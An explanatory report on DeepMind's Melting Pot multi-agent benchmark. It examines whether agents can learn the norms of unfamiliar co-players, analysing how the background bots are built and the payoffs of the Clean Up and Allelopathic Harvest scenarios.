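# Testing norm adaptation with unfamiliar co-players in Melting Pot

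## Norms, conventions and the problem of unfamiliar co-players

Melting Pot is a suite of multi-agent games from the AI laboratory DeepMind, built to test how trained agents behave among players they have never met. Agents first learn a game by playing it together. Testers then place them among strangers, who may share food differently, keep to different routes, or punish conduct that the agents' earlier companions tolerated. People face a similar problem when they change jobs or move to another country, and most of them work out how things are done and fit in. Some of Melting Pot's games should show whether artificial agents can do this too. Judging whether they do requires vocabulary from reinforcement learning and from the study of norms in law, economics and sociology, two fields that use words rather differently.

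### Learning in company

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule that turns what it observes into actions) to collect more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this in a shared world, which researchers usually describe as a Markov game. At each step, every player $i$ receives a partial observation of the state, picks an action, and gets its own reward $r_i$. The rewards and the next state depend on everyone's actions. For each player, the other players are part of the environment, and they make it harder to learn in because they are also learning and so keep changing.

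Let $V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ be the total reward that player $i$ can expect from policy $\pi_i$ when the others play $\pi_{-i}$. Training raises this expected reward with the co-players the agent trained with, but guarantees nothing about its reward with others.

Suppose two agents learn to pass each other in a narrow corridor. Each earns one point if both keep left or both keep right, and nothing if they collide. If they settle on left, they score a point at every meeting, but the training score doesn't show whether an agent has learned "keep left" or "keep to whichever side the others keep to", since both policies produce the same steps. Among strangers who keep right, an agent that always keeps left collides every time, while a flexible agent adapts after a meeting or two. The first agent has overfitted to its co-players, much as an image classifier can overfit to its training pictures.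 *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) tests agents with unfamiliar players for this reason. Without such a test, researchers may mistake agents' increasingly close fit to one another for progress. The agents already know the map and the rules when the test begins, so the main change is in who they play with.

### Social dilemmas

People passing in a corridor all want the same outcome, which makes it easier for them to coordinate. Most Melting Pot scenarios mix shared and opposed interests, and some are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by acting in its own interest even though all would be better off if everyone cooperated.

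Suppose four players have one coin each and can put it in a common pot, which is doubled and split equally among all four. A player who contributes gets back only half a coin from its own contribution, whatever the others do, so keeping the coin always looks better. But if everyone reasons this way, they each end with one coin, when they could have had two each by all contributing. A player who keeps its coin while the other three contribute ends with two and a half. This is called free riding, which means benefiting from what others provide without contributing.

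Punishing anyone who holds back with a fine of more than half a coin makes contributing the better choice for each player. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) write that norms can also settle which way of cooperating a group will use. A group may have several ways to cooperate, and members who each cooperate in their own way may do no better than members who don't cooperate at all.

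Dilemmas also complicate any test that relies on reward. A newcomer placed with three contributors who never fine anyone earns the most by free riding. It scores very well and has, in a sense, adapted to its co-players, but few people would say it fits in.

### Convention, sanction, norm

A convention is a regular behaviour in a group that each member does well to follow because the others do. Driving on the right is the usual example, since the left would work just as well if everyone drove on it. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar definition but leaves out the benefit to each member. It defines a convention as a pattern that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. In the paper's thought experiment, a person's memories of one behaviour are replaced with memories of another. The person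 is sensitive to convention if they then lean towards the replacement, and lean further the more memories are replaced. Researchers can't edit people's memories this way, but they can do something close to it with artificial agents by changing what the residents do and watching whether the newcomer changes too.

A sanction is a response by others that rewards a behaviour or, more often in this literature, punishes it. Vinitsky and colleagues use the car horn as an example. Every moment when another driver is within earshot is an opportunity to sanction; a honk expresses disapproval, and they count silence as approval. Drivers also honk to warn of danger, so the sound alone doesn't show which is meant. A honk can work as a sanction because it is common knowledge among drivers that honking can be a reprimand. In their simulations, Vinitsky and colleagues remove the ambiguity by having agents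 disapprove with a beam that punishes whoever it hits, and every agent knows what the beam means.

Human sanctions are often hard to interpret. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of silence, avoidance and exclusion, from which offenders can tell that they did something wrong but not what it was. Leibo and colleagues add that a sanction also informs bystanders. Everyone who sees a frown across a dinner table can learn from it, whereas a penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning affects the agent that receives it.

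In this report, a norm is a shared classification of behaviour as permitted or not, enforced by sanctions. Talking loudly in a cinema, for example, is easy and perhaps pleasant, but the audience treats it as unacceptable and hushes the talker.

Vinitsky and colleagues define norms as patterns of group behaviour that rest on decentralised approval and disapproval. Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast start instead from how a group classifies behaviour, in a 2012 model that Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) restate in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In this model, something in the group, whether a court or just informal talk among members, labels acts as punishable or not. The model must then explain how ordinary members come to punish at all, even though doing so leaves them somewhat worse off, and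 how they come to punish the same acts. Once they do, stable compliance follows.

Leibo and colleagues instead call a behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages its opposite. The convention is therefore about whom to sanction and for what, and it must hold widely among people who are mostly strangers to one another. Their group set out an earlier version of the theory in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) draws simpler distinctions, in which mere conventions carry no expectation of sanctions, norms do, and moral rules bind people through inner conviction whatever others do.

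These definitions overlap considerably for the cases that matter here. Driving on the right is a convention by any definition, and it is also a norm because other drivers honk at people who violate it. It helps to ask whether a practice would survive if all punishment stopped. Driving on the right probably would, because drivers would still want to avoid head-on collisions, but staying quiet in the cinema might not.

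The choice between behaviour and classification makes one practical difference, because a classification also covers acts that nobody has tried yet. If the residents punish a newcomer for stepping on one flower bed, an agent that then avoids that bed has learned from the punishment, but it has grasped the norm only if it also avoids other flower beds. Vinitsky and colleagues give each agent a classifier that predicts whether the group would disapprove of what the agent sees, so the dispute over definitions is narrower than it first appears.

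Norms can also be arbitrary, which makes them hard for an outsider to guess. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* gives the example of religious dissenters who accepted persecution rather than make the sign of the cross with a different number of fingers. A visitor could not work out that rule by reasoning about physical consequences. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that agents can spot norms by looking for collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain. This should work well for rules like the one about the sign of the cross, but badly for norms that require what people would have done anyway.

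### Normative competence

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell use the term normative competence for the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours, and adjust future conduct accordingly. In *NormGym*, a benchmark for this ability, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a new employee on her first day at a care home, who has to learn, among other things, when and how she may change the television channel. Suppose she changes it and the room goes quiet. She has to recognise the quiet as disapproval and connect it with changing the channel rather than with standing in front of the screen. She then adjusts by asking before she touches the remote control, and perhaps also by stopping the next newcomer from making the same mistake, since adjusting includes enforcing the norm as well as complying with it. Attributing the disapproval to the right behaviour seems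 to be the hardest step, because the quiet fits several explanations and she may need to watch what happens to other people before she can choose between them.

There is a formal version too. Let $C(s,a)$ label each action $a$ in each state $s$ as permissible or not, let $\sigma$ specify how the members of a group respond to violations, and let $\pi^*$ be the joint policy by which they live. Together these make up a normative environment $\theta = (C, \sigma, \pi^*)$. The newcomer doesn't know $\theta$, so it holds a belief over the possibilities and updates that belief as it goes. Given a distribution $\mu$ over such environments, a policy $\pi_j$ is $\varepsilon$-competent if it achieves a value within $\varepsilon$ of what an agent that knew $\theta$ from the start would achieve. Taking the average over $\mu$, one can write the condition as

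$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu}\big[\,V_\theta(\pi^{\text{informed}}) - V_\theta(\pi_j)\,\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $V_\theta$ includes material rewards and the losses from sanctions. If the only way to learn a rule is to break it and take the punishment, $\varepsilon$ cannot fall below the price of that lesson.

The verbal definition describes a process of noticing, attributing and adjusting, but the formula depends only on the value the agent ends up with. An agent that never registers a sanction can therefore satisfy the formula if $\mu$ contains only communities where some cautious habit happens to be rewarded. Much of the difficulty with Melting Pot comes from this difference, because its main score, the average reward of the agents under test, is much closer to the formula than to the verbal definition.

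Hadfield and her co-authors also separate competence from compliance. They measure compliance by counting the sanctionable acts an agent commits beyond those in the group's equilibrium behaviour, whether or not anyone punishes those acts. A competent agent may break the rules whenever it can avoid punishment. In the coin game, the newcomer that free rides under a rule nobody enforces does well on competence and badly on compliance.

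### Four ways to do well among strangers

In a more detailed version of the corridor example, the residents keep right and fire the punishing beam at anyone who walks on the left. They also pause at the doorway before going in, a habit that nobody enforces. A newcomer arrives from a population that kept left, and by the end of the episode it has a good score. It could have earned that score in at least four ways.

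The agent might have used one robust policy, such as waiting until the corridor is empty and then crossing. This works whether people keep right, keep left or have no rule, and the agent doesn't need to know anything about them.

The agent might have responded to payoffs. It walked on the left, was hit by the beam, and moved over, just as it would have moved off a patch of floor that penalised it. An agent that responds this way learns from being hit but not from seeing others hit. Testing without further training doesn't rule out this explanation, because an agent with memory can change its behaviour within an episode while its network weights stay fixed.

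An agent that behaves correctly in an unfamiliar group may be copying the majority. It might walk on the right and pause at the doorway because everyone else does. Copying is easy and often sensible, and when the majority's habits match the group's rules, it looks exactly like understanding. Wynn and colleagues separated habits from rules in a study of language models, and found that the models picked up a group's unenforced habits along with its enforced rule.

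The agent might instead have inferred what the residents permit and why they punish. It saw someone get hit for walking on the left and someone else skip the pause without trouble, and concluded that only the side matters. This agent can predict what will happen to the next person who walks on the left, and it could help enforce the rule if expected to. Of the possible explanations, only this one would make the agent normatively competent under Hadfield et al.'s verbal definition.

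All four newcomers may earn the same reward. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the situation by switching the side the residents keep to, adding or removing a habit that nobody enforces, or letting the newcomer see others punished before it has made a mistake itself. Even then the categories overlap. An agent trained in hundreds of corridors with different rules might learn, from its own payoffs alone, that a beam hitting another agent is a warning that it could be hit soon too. By any behavioral test that agent is making an inference, however it learned to do so, and it isn't obvious that we should require more than that.

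Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. A spelling test that a teacher dictates in a noisy hall has poor construct validity because the marks depend partly on hearing. Li and colleagues raise this concern about their own benchmark, where success alone doesn't show that a model inferred the norm instead of imitating what it saw. The same concern applies to Melting Pot. Its main score is only a reward, so a high score among strangers may not show which of the four an agent has done.

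## How the unfamiliar co-players are built: the case of Clean Up

The unfamiliar co-players in a Melting Pot test are bots that DeepMind's researchers prepare in advance. A scenario places the agents under test (the focal population) with a set of these bots (the background population) in a game world called the substrate. The bots have finished learning before the test starts, so a newcomer can learn a norm from them only if the designers' procedure gave them one. Clean Up, a game about an orchard and a river that gets dirty, is a good place to look for such a norm. It has nine scenarios, and some of its bots follow rules written by hand.

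### Making a bot

Designers start from a behaviour they want to see, such as always cleaning the river, and look for a reward that will produce it. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, explain that the game software emits an event whenever players interact with each other or with the world, for example when one eats an apple or hits another with a beam. A designer can restrict an event to particular players or places and reward the bot each time it occurs. These events carry information that players don't normally have, so the bot's learning problem is much easier than that of the focal agents, which have to learn from the pixels they see and the game's own reward.

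The designers gave bots in a capture-the-flag game 1 point for zapping an opponent, 2 for zapping the opponent carrying the flag, 5 for picking up the other team's flag and 25 for capturing it. In Commons Harvest, where patches of apples die if players pick every apple, Agapiou and colleagues instead penalized some bots for every use of the zapping beam, which produced bots that gather apples and never zap. Other bots in the same game had no special reward, but they trained alongside bots that earned points for zapping and learned to zap readily.

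The second step is to train the bots so that they still behave as intended when they meet focal agents they haven't trained with. To do this, the designers add training partners that are likely to behave as focal agents will. For a rock-paper-scissors game, they trained specialists in rock, paper and scissors alongside "free" bots that received only the game's true reward. These added partners usually don't appear in the finished scenario.

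Finally, the designers run 10 to 30 episodes in which each candidate plays with other fixed bots, some from its own training group and some from elsewhere. They reject any candidate that doesn't do what its reward was meant to teach. This check is sensible but narrow. A bot rewarded for cleaning during training passes if it cleans, but the check doesn't test whether a stranger could work out the bot's rule by watching it, or whether the bot does anything about players who break the rule.

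### The puppet method

Some behaviours are awkward to express as a single reward, such as the designers' example of "clean the river, but only while others are cleaning". A bot learning this from rewards would have to learn how to clean and when to clean at the same time, and it might learn a slightly different condition from the one its designer intended. The designers therefore use what they call a puppet, in which a neural network learns the skills and a short Python program decides which skill to use.

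Each skill belongs to a goal, and each goal corresponds to a game event, such as removing some dirt or eating an apple. The network receives the current goal as a one-hot vector $g$, which is a list with a 1 in the position of that goal and 0 everywhere else. It converts $g$ into an embedding $e(g)$, a list of numbers that it learns during training. The embedding then enters the network's memory layer (an LSTM) together with the processed image of what the bot sees. The network's output is a set of sub-policies $\pi_z(a \mid x)$, each giving a probability for every action $a$ when the bot observes $x$. The bot acts on a weighted mixture of them:

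$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_z \alpha_z(e)\,\pi_z(a \mid x), \qquad \alpha_z(e) = \frac{\exp(e_z)}{\sum_{z'} \exp(e_{z'})}.$$

The second expression is the softmax function, which turns the numbers in the embedding into positive weights that add up to 1.

Suppose a bot has two sub-policies, and in some situation the first fires the cleaning beam with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. If the embedding for "clean" is $(2, 0)$, the weights on the sub-policies are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the bot fires the beam about 80 per cent of the time. If the goal changes to "eat", with embedding $(0, 2)$, the bot fires it about 20 per cent of the time in the same situation. The network learns the embeddings too, so nobody has to assign a sub-policy to each goal, and two goals that need similar movements can share one.

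During training, the designers switch the goal at random intervals and reward the network for pursuing the current one. In the 2.0 version, the network also estimates future reward separately for each goal and rescales each estimate, which should keep goals with large rewards from dominating goals with small ones. The design borrows from Feudal Networks, an architecture in which one part of a network sets goals for another part, but a puppet's goals come from outside the network.

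They come from the program, which consists of statements of the form "if this event happens, activate that behaviour". The contributors' guide in the Melting Pot code repository calls such a program a puppeteer. Contributors can register a bot either as a plain trained model or as a puppet with a puppeteer attached. For a bot that reciprocates cleaning, the puppeteer can be a few lines of Python. It needs little more than a count of the other players who are cleaning and a rule that sets the goal to "clean" when the count reaches a threshold and to "eat" otherwise. The network doesn't need to represent why its goal has changed.

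### Scale and control

The designers chose bots as co-players, rather than people or populations that had developed their own customs through long training, mainly for scale. Leibo and colleagues point out that making a new single-player test environment takes about as much work as making a new computer game. In a multi-agent game, a designer can create a new test by keeping the map and replacing the co-players. The first release had about 85 scenarios on 21 substrates, and the second has over 250 on more than 50. For a public contest in 2023, the organisers added 51 unseen scenarios on four substrates. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that they used either the original bots or new ones made by the same process. The bots can also improve over time, since any better learning algorithm can train the next generation.

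Puppets also give designers more control than ordinary trained bots do. A designer who wants a more suspicious reciprocator can raise its threshold without changing the network. With ordinary trained bots, the designer has to search for ones that happen to have the desired habit. The makers of another game, Allelopathic Harvest, did this when they selected bots for their planting habits.

The drawback is that a puppet can interact with others only in the ways its puppeteer and list of goals allow. Agapiou and colleagues think of training as a chance for groups of agents to form an artificial civil society with its own conventions, norms and institutions. The puppets in Clean Up have no such history. A person chose their custom, and they never had to agree on it or defend it against anyone.

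### The orchard and the river

Clean Up has seven players, who earn one point for each apple they collect. The apples grow in an orchard near a river that gathers pollution at a steady rate. The dirtier the river, the slower the apples grow, and past a certain level of pollution they stop growing. Players can only clean pollution a short distance in front of them, so they have to leave the orchard to do it. Cleaning earns no points, so players face the same temptation to free ride as in the example of the common pot.

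Players also have a second beam, which removes anyone it hits from the game for 50 steps and so keeps them from collecting apples during that time. Players could use it to punish those who never clean, but it works equally well for removing a rival near a ripe apple, and the rules don't assign it a purpose.

*Clean Up*, the documentation for a version that runs on the PettingZoo software library, lists the following values as the original defaults. From step 50 onwards, one more patch of river becomes dirty with probability 0.5 at each step. Apples grow at a maximum rate of 0.05, and the depletion threshold is 0.4, which suggests that growth stops once two fifths of the river is dirty. The cleaning beam takes 2 steps to recharge and the zapping beam takes 10. In this version, every player also receives a count of how many others cleaned during the current step, so a newcomer can tell how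 much cleaning is going on without looking at the river.

According to Agapiou and colleagues, apples grow at the best rate when two players clean at once. A group of seven therefore needs only two players in the river at any time, and the other five can eat. The scenarios differ in who cleans. The main score is the focal per-capita return, which is the average reward of the focal players only.

### Altruists, free riders and turn-takers

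In scenario 0, three focal players visit four altruists, which spend much of their time cleaning and rarely eat. The visitors do best if they never clean, because the residents don't react to this and leave so many apples that going to the river wastes a visitor's time. Agapiou and colleagues argue that eating is also best for the group, since total reward is highest when the visitors collect what the residents leave. That seems correct as a point about efficiency. But a visitor that copied the majority would clean and score badly, while one that had only ever learned to stay in the orchard would score very well without paying any attention to the residents. Its high score would come from exploiting the altruists' habits, even if they lose little by it.

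Scenario 1 reverses the roles. Four focal players are the residents, and three free riders join them, which eat and never clean. Here a high score depends on the focal players sustaining their own cooperation while others profit from it. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that all four should clean at the same time, so that the apples then grow faster than three free riders can eat them, and the cleaners return to find some left. (To estimate the best attainable score, the designers trained some agents directly on this scenario for their own reward. Those agents did no better than one acting at random, so it is hard to say what counts as a good score here.)

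The focal players might also use the beam on the free riders. Among people, this kind of punishment can change what the offender does next, and the threat of it can change what others do. But a bot designed never to clean won't start because someone zapped it. The beam can at most keep it out of the orchard for 50 steps. If a focal population had learned a good system of punishment in training, the part that reforms offenders would no longer work.

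In scenarios 2 and 3, three focal players visit four turn-taking bots, which all clean for 200 steps, then all eat for 200 steps, and repeat. The bots start by cleaning in scenario 2 and by eating in scenario 3. If nobody cleans during the 200 steps when the bots eat, the river can gain up to about a hundred new patches of dirt at the default rate, so some of the focal players should clean while the bots eat, and eat while the bots clean.

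This is closer to following a convention, because the visitors do well by fitting their behaviour to the residents' timetable, and a different timetable would call for different behaviour. But it isn't following a norm, because no bot responds if a visitor ignores the timetable. A visitor may not even need to notice the timetable. If it simply cleaned when the river looked dirty and ate when it didn't, it would keep to nearly the right schedule, both with these residents and with many other kinds.

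The two scenarios are useful to compare because the residents follow the same rule in both and differ only in what they do first. A population may have learned in training to watch what its co-players do at the start and then stick with one role. In scenario 2, it would see four cleaners and conclude that it can always eat. In scenario 3, it would see four players eating while the river fills with pollution. Leibo and colleagues warn that an agent that cooperates until someone defects, and then never cooperates again, would retaliate at once. If it retaliated with the beam, it would remove players who were about to start cleaning. An agent that handles both openings has shown some patience and flexibility, but this could come from a robust habit as easily as from recognising the alternation.

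### Reciprocators

The remaining five scenarios use bots that clean if enough others do. In scenario 4, six focal players are joined by one reciprocator, which, according to the 2.0 description, cleans whenever at least two other players are cleaning. The focal players can't leave all the work to it, because it stops when they stop. In scenario 5, five focal players are joined by two "suspicious" reciprocators, which wait for three cleaners. Scenario 6 has six focal players and one suspicious reciprocator.

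In all three, the focal players earn a high score by sustaining cooperation, and the bot's rule gives them a reason to do so. The 2021 description of scenario 6 shows how an otherwise sensible habit can fail. The suspicious bot in that version cleaned only if two others were cleaning, so it always joined as the third, although the river needs only two. If the focal agents have learned to count the players in the river and return to the orchard when there are more than two, one of them leaves. The bot then sees only one other cleaner and leaves too, and the remaining player can't keep the river clean alone. The focal players do better to accept three cleaners, the least bad arrangement available. To do this, they have to notice how this particular bot reacts to them, which is more than most of the other scenarios require.

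Scenario 7 reverses the mixture, with two focal players visiting five suspicious reciprocators. Agapiou and colleagues write that the focal population has to clean just once, at the start, "with at least three individuals". After that, the bots keep one another cleaning, and the focal players can safely free-ride. But there are only two focal players, so they can't supply three cleaners.

Suppose each bot cleans only while at least $k$ other players are cleaning. If all the bots are idle, $k$ focal players must clean to start them. Once all $n$ bots are cleaning, each has $n-1$ others cleaning alongside it, so the focal players need to supply only $k-(n-1)$ cleaners, or none if this is zero or less. Each threshold in the 2021 paper is one lower than in the 2.0 report. The 2021 paper has no scenario 7, so the last row of the table uses that paper's threshold for suspicious bots.

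| Scenario | Bots | Focal players | Focal cleaners to start / keep going, 2021 thresholds | Focal cleaners to start / keep going, 2.0 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 / 0 | 3 / 0 |

With the older threshold, scenario 7 works as intended. Both visitors clean briefly, all five bots join in, and the visitors leave for good. With the newer threshold, the visitors can't start the process by themselves. According to the 2.0 text, scenario 4 also goes best when one focal player cleans beside the bot. This fits a bot that needs one other cleaner, but is hard to reconcile with a bot that needs two, unless the bot keeps cleaning for a while after the others have left. The most likely explanation is that the 2.0 numbers include the bot itself among the cleaners. This is a guess from the wording,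 and the puppeteer's code, which sets the actual threshold, would show whether it is right.

Either way, a high score in scenario 7 means exploiting the residents' rule. Each of the five bots sees four others cleaning, which meets its condition for continuing, so all five keep cleaning while the two visitors eat. One can defend the visitors' behavior as efficient, as in scenario 0, because five cleaners are already more than the river needs. Still, it's hard to imagine five people doing this for long without anyone objecting.

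Scenario 8, the last, has six focal players and one "nice" reciprocator. In Robert Axelrod's work on repeated games, the source of the term, a nice strategy begins by cooperating. This bot cleans for at least the first 200 steps, whatever the others do. Free riders therefore benefit without cleaning, but the focal players score higher if some of them clean occasionally, which keeps the bot cleaning too.

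Contest entrants learned to use these triggers. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes a Clean Up scenario in which one focal agent cleaning was enough to make the bots start cleaning. The focal agents first lined up in different parts of the map to recognise one another, then got the bots to start cleaning, and after that only ate.

One of the top six teams, Marlshmallows, programmed its agents by hand instead of training them. Its players line up at the west wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water become cleaners while the rest harvest. A cleaner leaves to eat if, in the last 20 steps, it has seen no dirt or has seen enough other players in the water (two for one cleaner, three for the other). It returns to cleaning after three steps in the grass without seeing an apple. Anyone can read the program to check whether it infers anything about the residents, which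 is debatable for a trained network. Its rules cover dirt, apples, the number of other players and staying out of range of the residents' beams, but not what the residents approve of.

### Scripted regularities and enforced norms

Agapiou and colleagues say that a common use of visitor mode, where bots outnumber focal players, is to test whether a newcomer can observe the residents' conventions and norms and "act accordingly". Clean Up has four visitor scenarios, one with altruists, two with turn-takers, and one with five suspicious reciprocators. In all four, a visitor does best by doing something different from the residents. It should eat while the altruists clean, work opposite shifts to the turn-takers, and leave the cleaning to the reciprocators once they have started. A visitor can act accordingly without imitating the residents, but one that always benefits from others' cleaning and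 never cleans hasn't learned the convention, and the score rewards roughly that behavior in two of the four scenarios.

All these populations behave regularly enough for a newcomer to predict them, but regular behavior alone isn't a norm. A norm also needs a shared classification of behavior as acceptable or not, and sanctions to uphold it. The altruists have neither. They clean, but they don't act on any standard that makes it wrong for a visitor not to clean. The turn-takers follow a timetable but don't respond to players who ignore it. None of the nine descriptions gives the bots a rule for zapping players who fail to clean, although the game includes a beam they could use for this.

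The reciprocators are a harder case. Their rule, "clean if enough others do", could be called a punishment for free riding, but it looks more like a policy for avoiding wasted effort. When a bot stops cleaning because too few others are cleaning, the free riders do get fewer apples, and in scenario 4 this gives the focal players a reason to contribute. But the withdrawal isn't aimed at anyone. It hurts the one focal player who kept cleaning as much as the five who didn't, and it depends only on how many players are cleaning, regardless of who has done their share. In scenario 7, a rule against shirking would apply first to the two visitors who never clean again after the opening, yet the reciprocators don't withdraw, because the number of cleaners stays high without those two.

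In the two-player game Coins, Melting Pot's designers scripted bots that do something closer to sanctioning. Each player has a colour. Collecting any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2. One bot takes only coins of its own colour until the focal player has taken three of them within 150 steps. It then takes coins of every colour for the next 150 steps before it returns to cooperating. A harsher bot reacts to a single wrong coin. Two others respond with spite first, going out of their way to collect the focal player's coins even to their own detriment. Each of these bots responds to a specific type of act with a loss for the player who did it, and then allows cooperation to resume. The focal player earns most by taking only coins of its own colour. But Coins has no group, only one bot and one newcomer. The punishment could just as well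 be a private grudge, because there is no bystander to learn from and nobody else who might share the bot's view.

Scripted bots can uphold a norm well enough to test whether newcomers adapt to it, even though the bots don't recognise the rule they follow. If several actors played strict residents and reliably fined anyone who walked on the grass, a visitor could learn the rule from them even if the actors didn't believe in it. The Clean Up bots fall short for this purpose because they don't enforce anything, but a designer could change that. A study of how norms arise, or of how a community's norms change, does need residents that hold the norm in some form of their own, as the agents of Vinitsky and colleagues do with their learned classifiers of what the group disapproves of.

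The puppet method seems able to produce bots that punish players who don't clean. The game's events can already identify the players involved, so a puppeteer could record who has cleaned in the last 200 steps and, when someone hasn't, switch its bot's goal from eating to zapping that player. Six such bots would classify players the same way and act on that classification. A single newcomer could learn the rule by being zapped or, if one of the residents occasionally broke the rule, by seeing that resident zapped.

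## Visiting a population with a different convention: Allelopathic Harvest

In Allelopathic Harvest, visitors who prefer red berries join residents who plant green ones, and players can punish one another in two stages. The game is therefore probably the closest Melting Pot comes to testing whether a newcomer fits in with local norms. However, its payoffs reward a visitor for going along with the residents even if nobody punishes anything.

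### The rules of the field

Sixteen players share a field of 348 berry plants. An episode lasts 2,000 steps and starts with 116 plants each of red, green and blue, all unripe. Eating a ripe berry gives a player 2 points if it is the player's preferred colour and 1 point otherwise, and the plant then has to ripen again. By default, eight players prefer red, eight prefer green and nobody prefers blue.

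Players can also change the colour of an unripe plant with a planting beam. Planting earns no points, and everyone who later eats from the field shares the benefit, so players are tempted to leave it to others. The benefit comes from the ripening rule. At each step, an unripe berry ripens with probability

$$p = 5 \times 10^{-6}\, n,$$

where $n$ is the number of plants of its colour in the whole field. The more common a colour is, the faster each of its berries ripens. (Allelopathy is the biological term for plants suppressing their neighbours, and in this game every colour suppresses the other two.)

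A player sees only a small part of the field, but it can partly infer what other players have been doing from their colours. A player who plants takes on the colour they planted. Eating can randomly turn a player white, which becomes less likely as the field approaches a single colour. A red player in a green field has therefore planted red fairly recently, and a white player has probably been eating without planting. Residents could punish either one without having seen them plant or eat.

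Players can punish each other with a zapping beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a visible mark. A second hit within 50 steps removes the target for 25 steps and costs it 10 points. Otherwise, the mark fades. *Allelopathic Harvest Open*, the documentation for a version of the game in the PettingZoo library, calls these graduated sanctions, and they do look like a warning followed by a fine. But the beam recharges in 4 steps, so by the written rules one player can deliver both hits while the target is still frozen, before it has a chance to heed the warning.

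### What a single colour is worth

Suppose every berry is unripe, and let $n_r$, $n_g$ and $n_b$ be the numbers of red, green and blue plants. Each colour has $n$ plants that each ripen with probability $5 \times 10^{-6} n$, so the expected number of berries ripening per step is

$$5 \times 10^{-6}\,(n_r^2 + n_g^2 + n_b^2).$$

With 116 plants of each colour, this is about 0.20. With 348 plants of one colour, it is about 0.61, three times as many.

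For players who prefer red, each red berry counts double, so the reward available to them per step is

$$W = 5 \times 10^{-6}\,(2n_r^2 + n_g^2 + n_b^2).$$

This comes to 0.27 in an evenly mixed field, 0.61 in an all-green one and 1.21 in an all-red one. Nobody starves in a monoculture under these rewards, although *Allelopathic Harvest Open* lists monocultures that starve one group among the game's bad outcomes. Even a player who prefers red does more than twice as well in an all-green field as in a mixed one.

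If all sixteen players share these berries equally for the whole episode, a player who prefers red gets about 34 points in the mixed field, 76 in the green one and 151 in the red one. Real scores will be lower, since recolouring takes time and an uneaten ripe berry delays the next one.

Suppose the field is all green and four visitors who prefer red recolour twelve plants each. The remaining 300 green plants produce 0.45 berries per step, down from 0.61. The 48 red plants ripen very slowly because there are so few of them, and they add only about 0.02 points per step. The reward available to the visitors therefore falls by more than a fifth, to 0.47 points per step.

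As the visitors plant more red, their reward falls until a third of the field is red, and it returns to its all-green level only when two thirds of the field, or 232 plants, are red. Four visitors are unlikely to get that far against twelve residents who keep planting green. If everyone plants at the same rate and hits unripe plants at random, the field settles at one quarter red, which leaves the visitors with a reward of 0.42. The reward of residents who prefer green falls from 1.21 to 0.72, a larger loss than the visitors'. These figures agree with what Leibo and colleagues wrote about an early version of this scenario, that visitors who persist can only make everyone worse off.

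A visitor that cares only about berries does best to accept the green field, even if nobody ever sanctions it by zapping.

It also has a simple way to decide when to give up on red. Recolouring a blue plant red adds $2(2n_r + 1)$ to the bracket in the formula for $W$, and recolouring it green adds $2n_g + 1$, so red is the better choice until green plants outnumber red ones by about two to one. If the residents recolour equal numbers of red and blue plants green, they reach this ratio when green covers half the field, after 58 plantings, or about five per resident. A visitor following this rule would start with its own custom and soon switch to the local one. To an observer, the visitor would seem to have noticed the convention and deferred to it, even though it had only estimated how many berries there were of each colour.

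### A game made for studying conventions

Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, introduced the game with 24 players, 685 plants and five colours. They wanted to show that a group can arrive at a convention through habit, with agents that gradually learn which actions have paid off and never plan ahead. In their version, the chance of ripening rises ever more steeply as a colour spreads. (The formula in their appendix gives probabilities above 1 at the numbers of plants in the game, so it presumably contains a misprint.)

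A group counts as more conventional the further the mix of colours in its field is from the mix its players' tastes predict. If every player planted their favourite colour, and all were equally good at planting, each colour's share of the field would match the share of players who like it. With twelve players who like green and four who like red, three quarters of the field would be green. If the field is greener than that, some of the players who like red are planting green or not planting at all.

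Köster and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, no single player gains by abandoning a monoculture, even if it prefers another colour. Their argument carries over to Melting Pot's gentler ripening rule if it is stated in terms of a colour's total output. Let $G(x)$ be the berries that a colour produces per step when it covers a share $x$ of the field. A deviator recolours a share $\delta$ and values its own colour $t$ times as much as the dominant one. It loses by deviating if

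$$t < \frac{G(1) - G(1-\delta)}{G(\delta)}.$$

The numerator is the output lost from the dominant colour, and the denominator is the output gained from the new one. In Melting Pot, output grows with the square of the share, so the right-hand side equals $2/\delta - 1$, which is 13.5 for the 48 plants in the earlier example. The switch would benefit the visitors only if red berries were worth more than 13.5 times as much to them as green ones, but they are worth only twice as much.

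The simulations support this. When Köster and colleagues started each episode with an all-yellow field, groups with four different tastes learned to stop both planting and zapping, so an established colour can survive without anyone enforcing it. Even a population in which everyone preferred red made little effort to change the yellow field.

Getting from a mixed field to a single colour was much harder. Four equal groups kept planting over one another's work because each wanted a different colour. Populations whose players all preferred the same colour did better, but they stopped when about 58 per cent of the field was that colour. Beyond that, each player preferred to eat and let others plant. In a longer run with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 players, two of the smaller groups eventually gave up their own colours and helped the largest group plant red.

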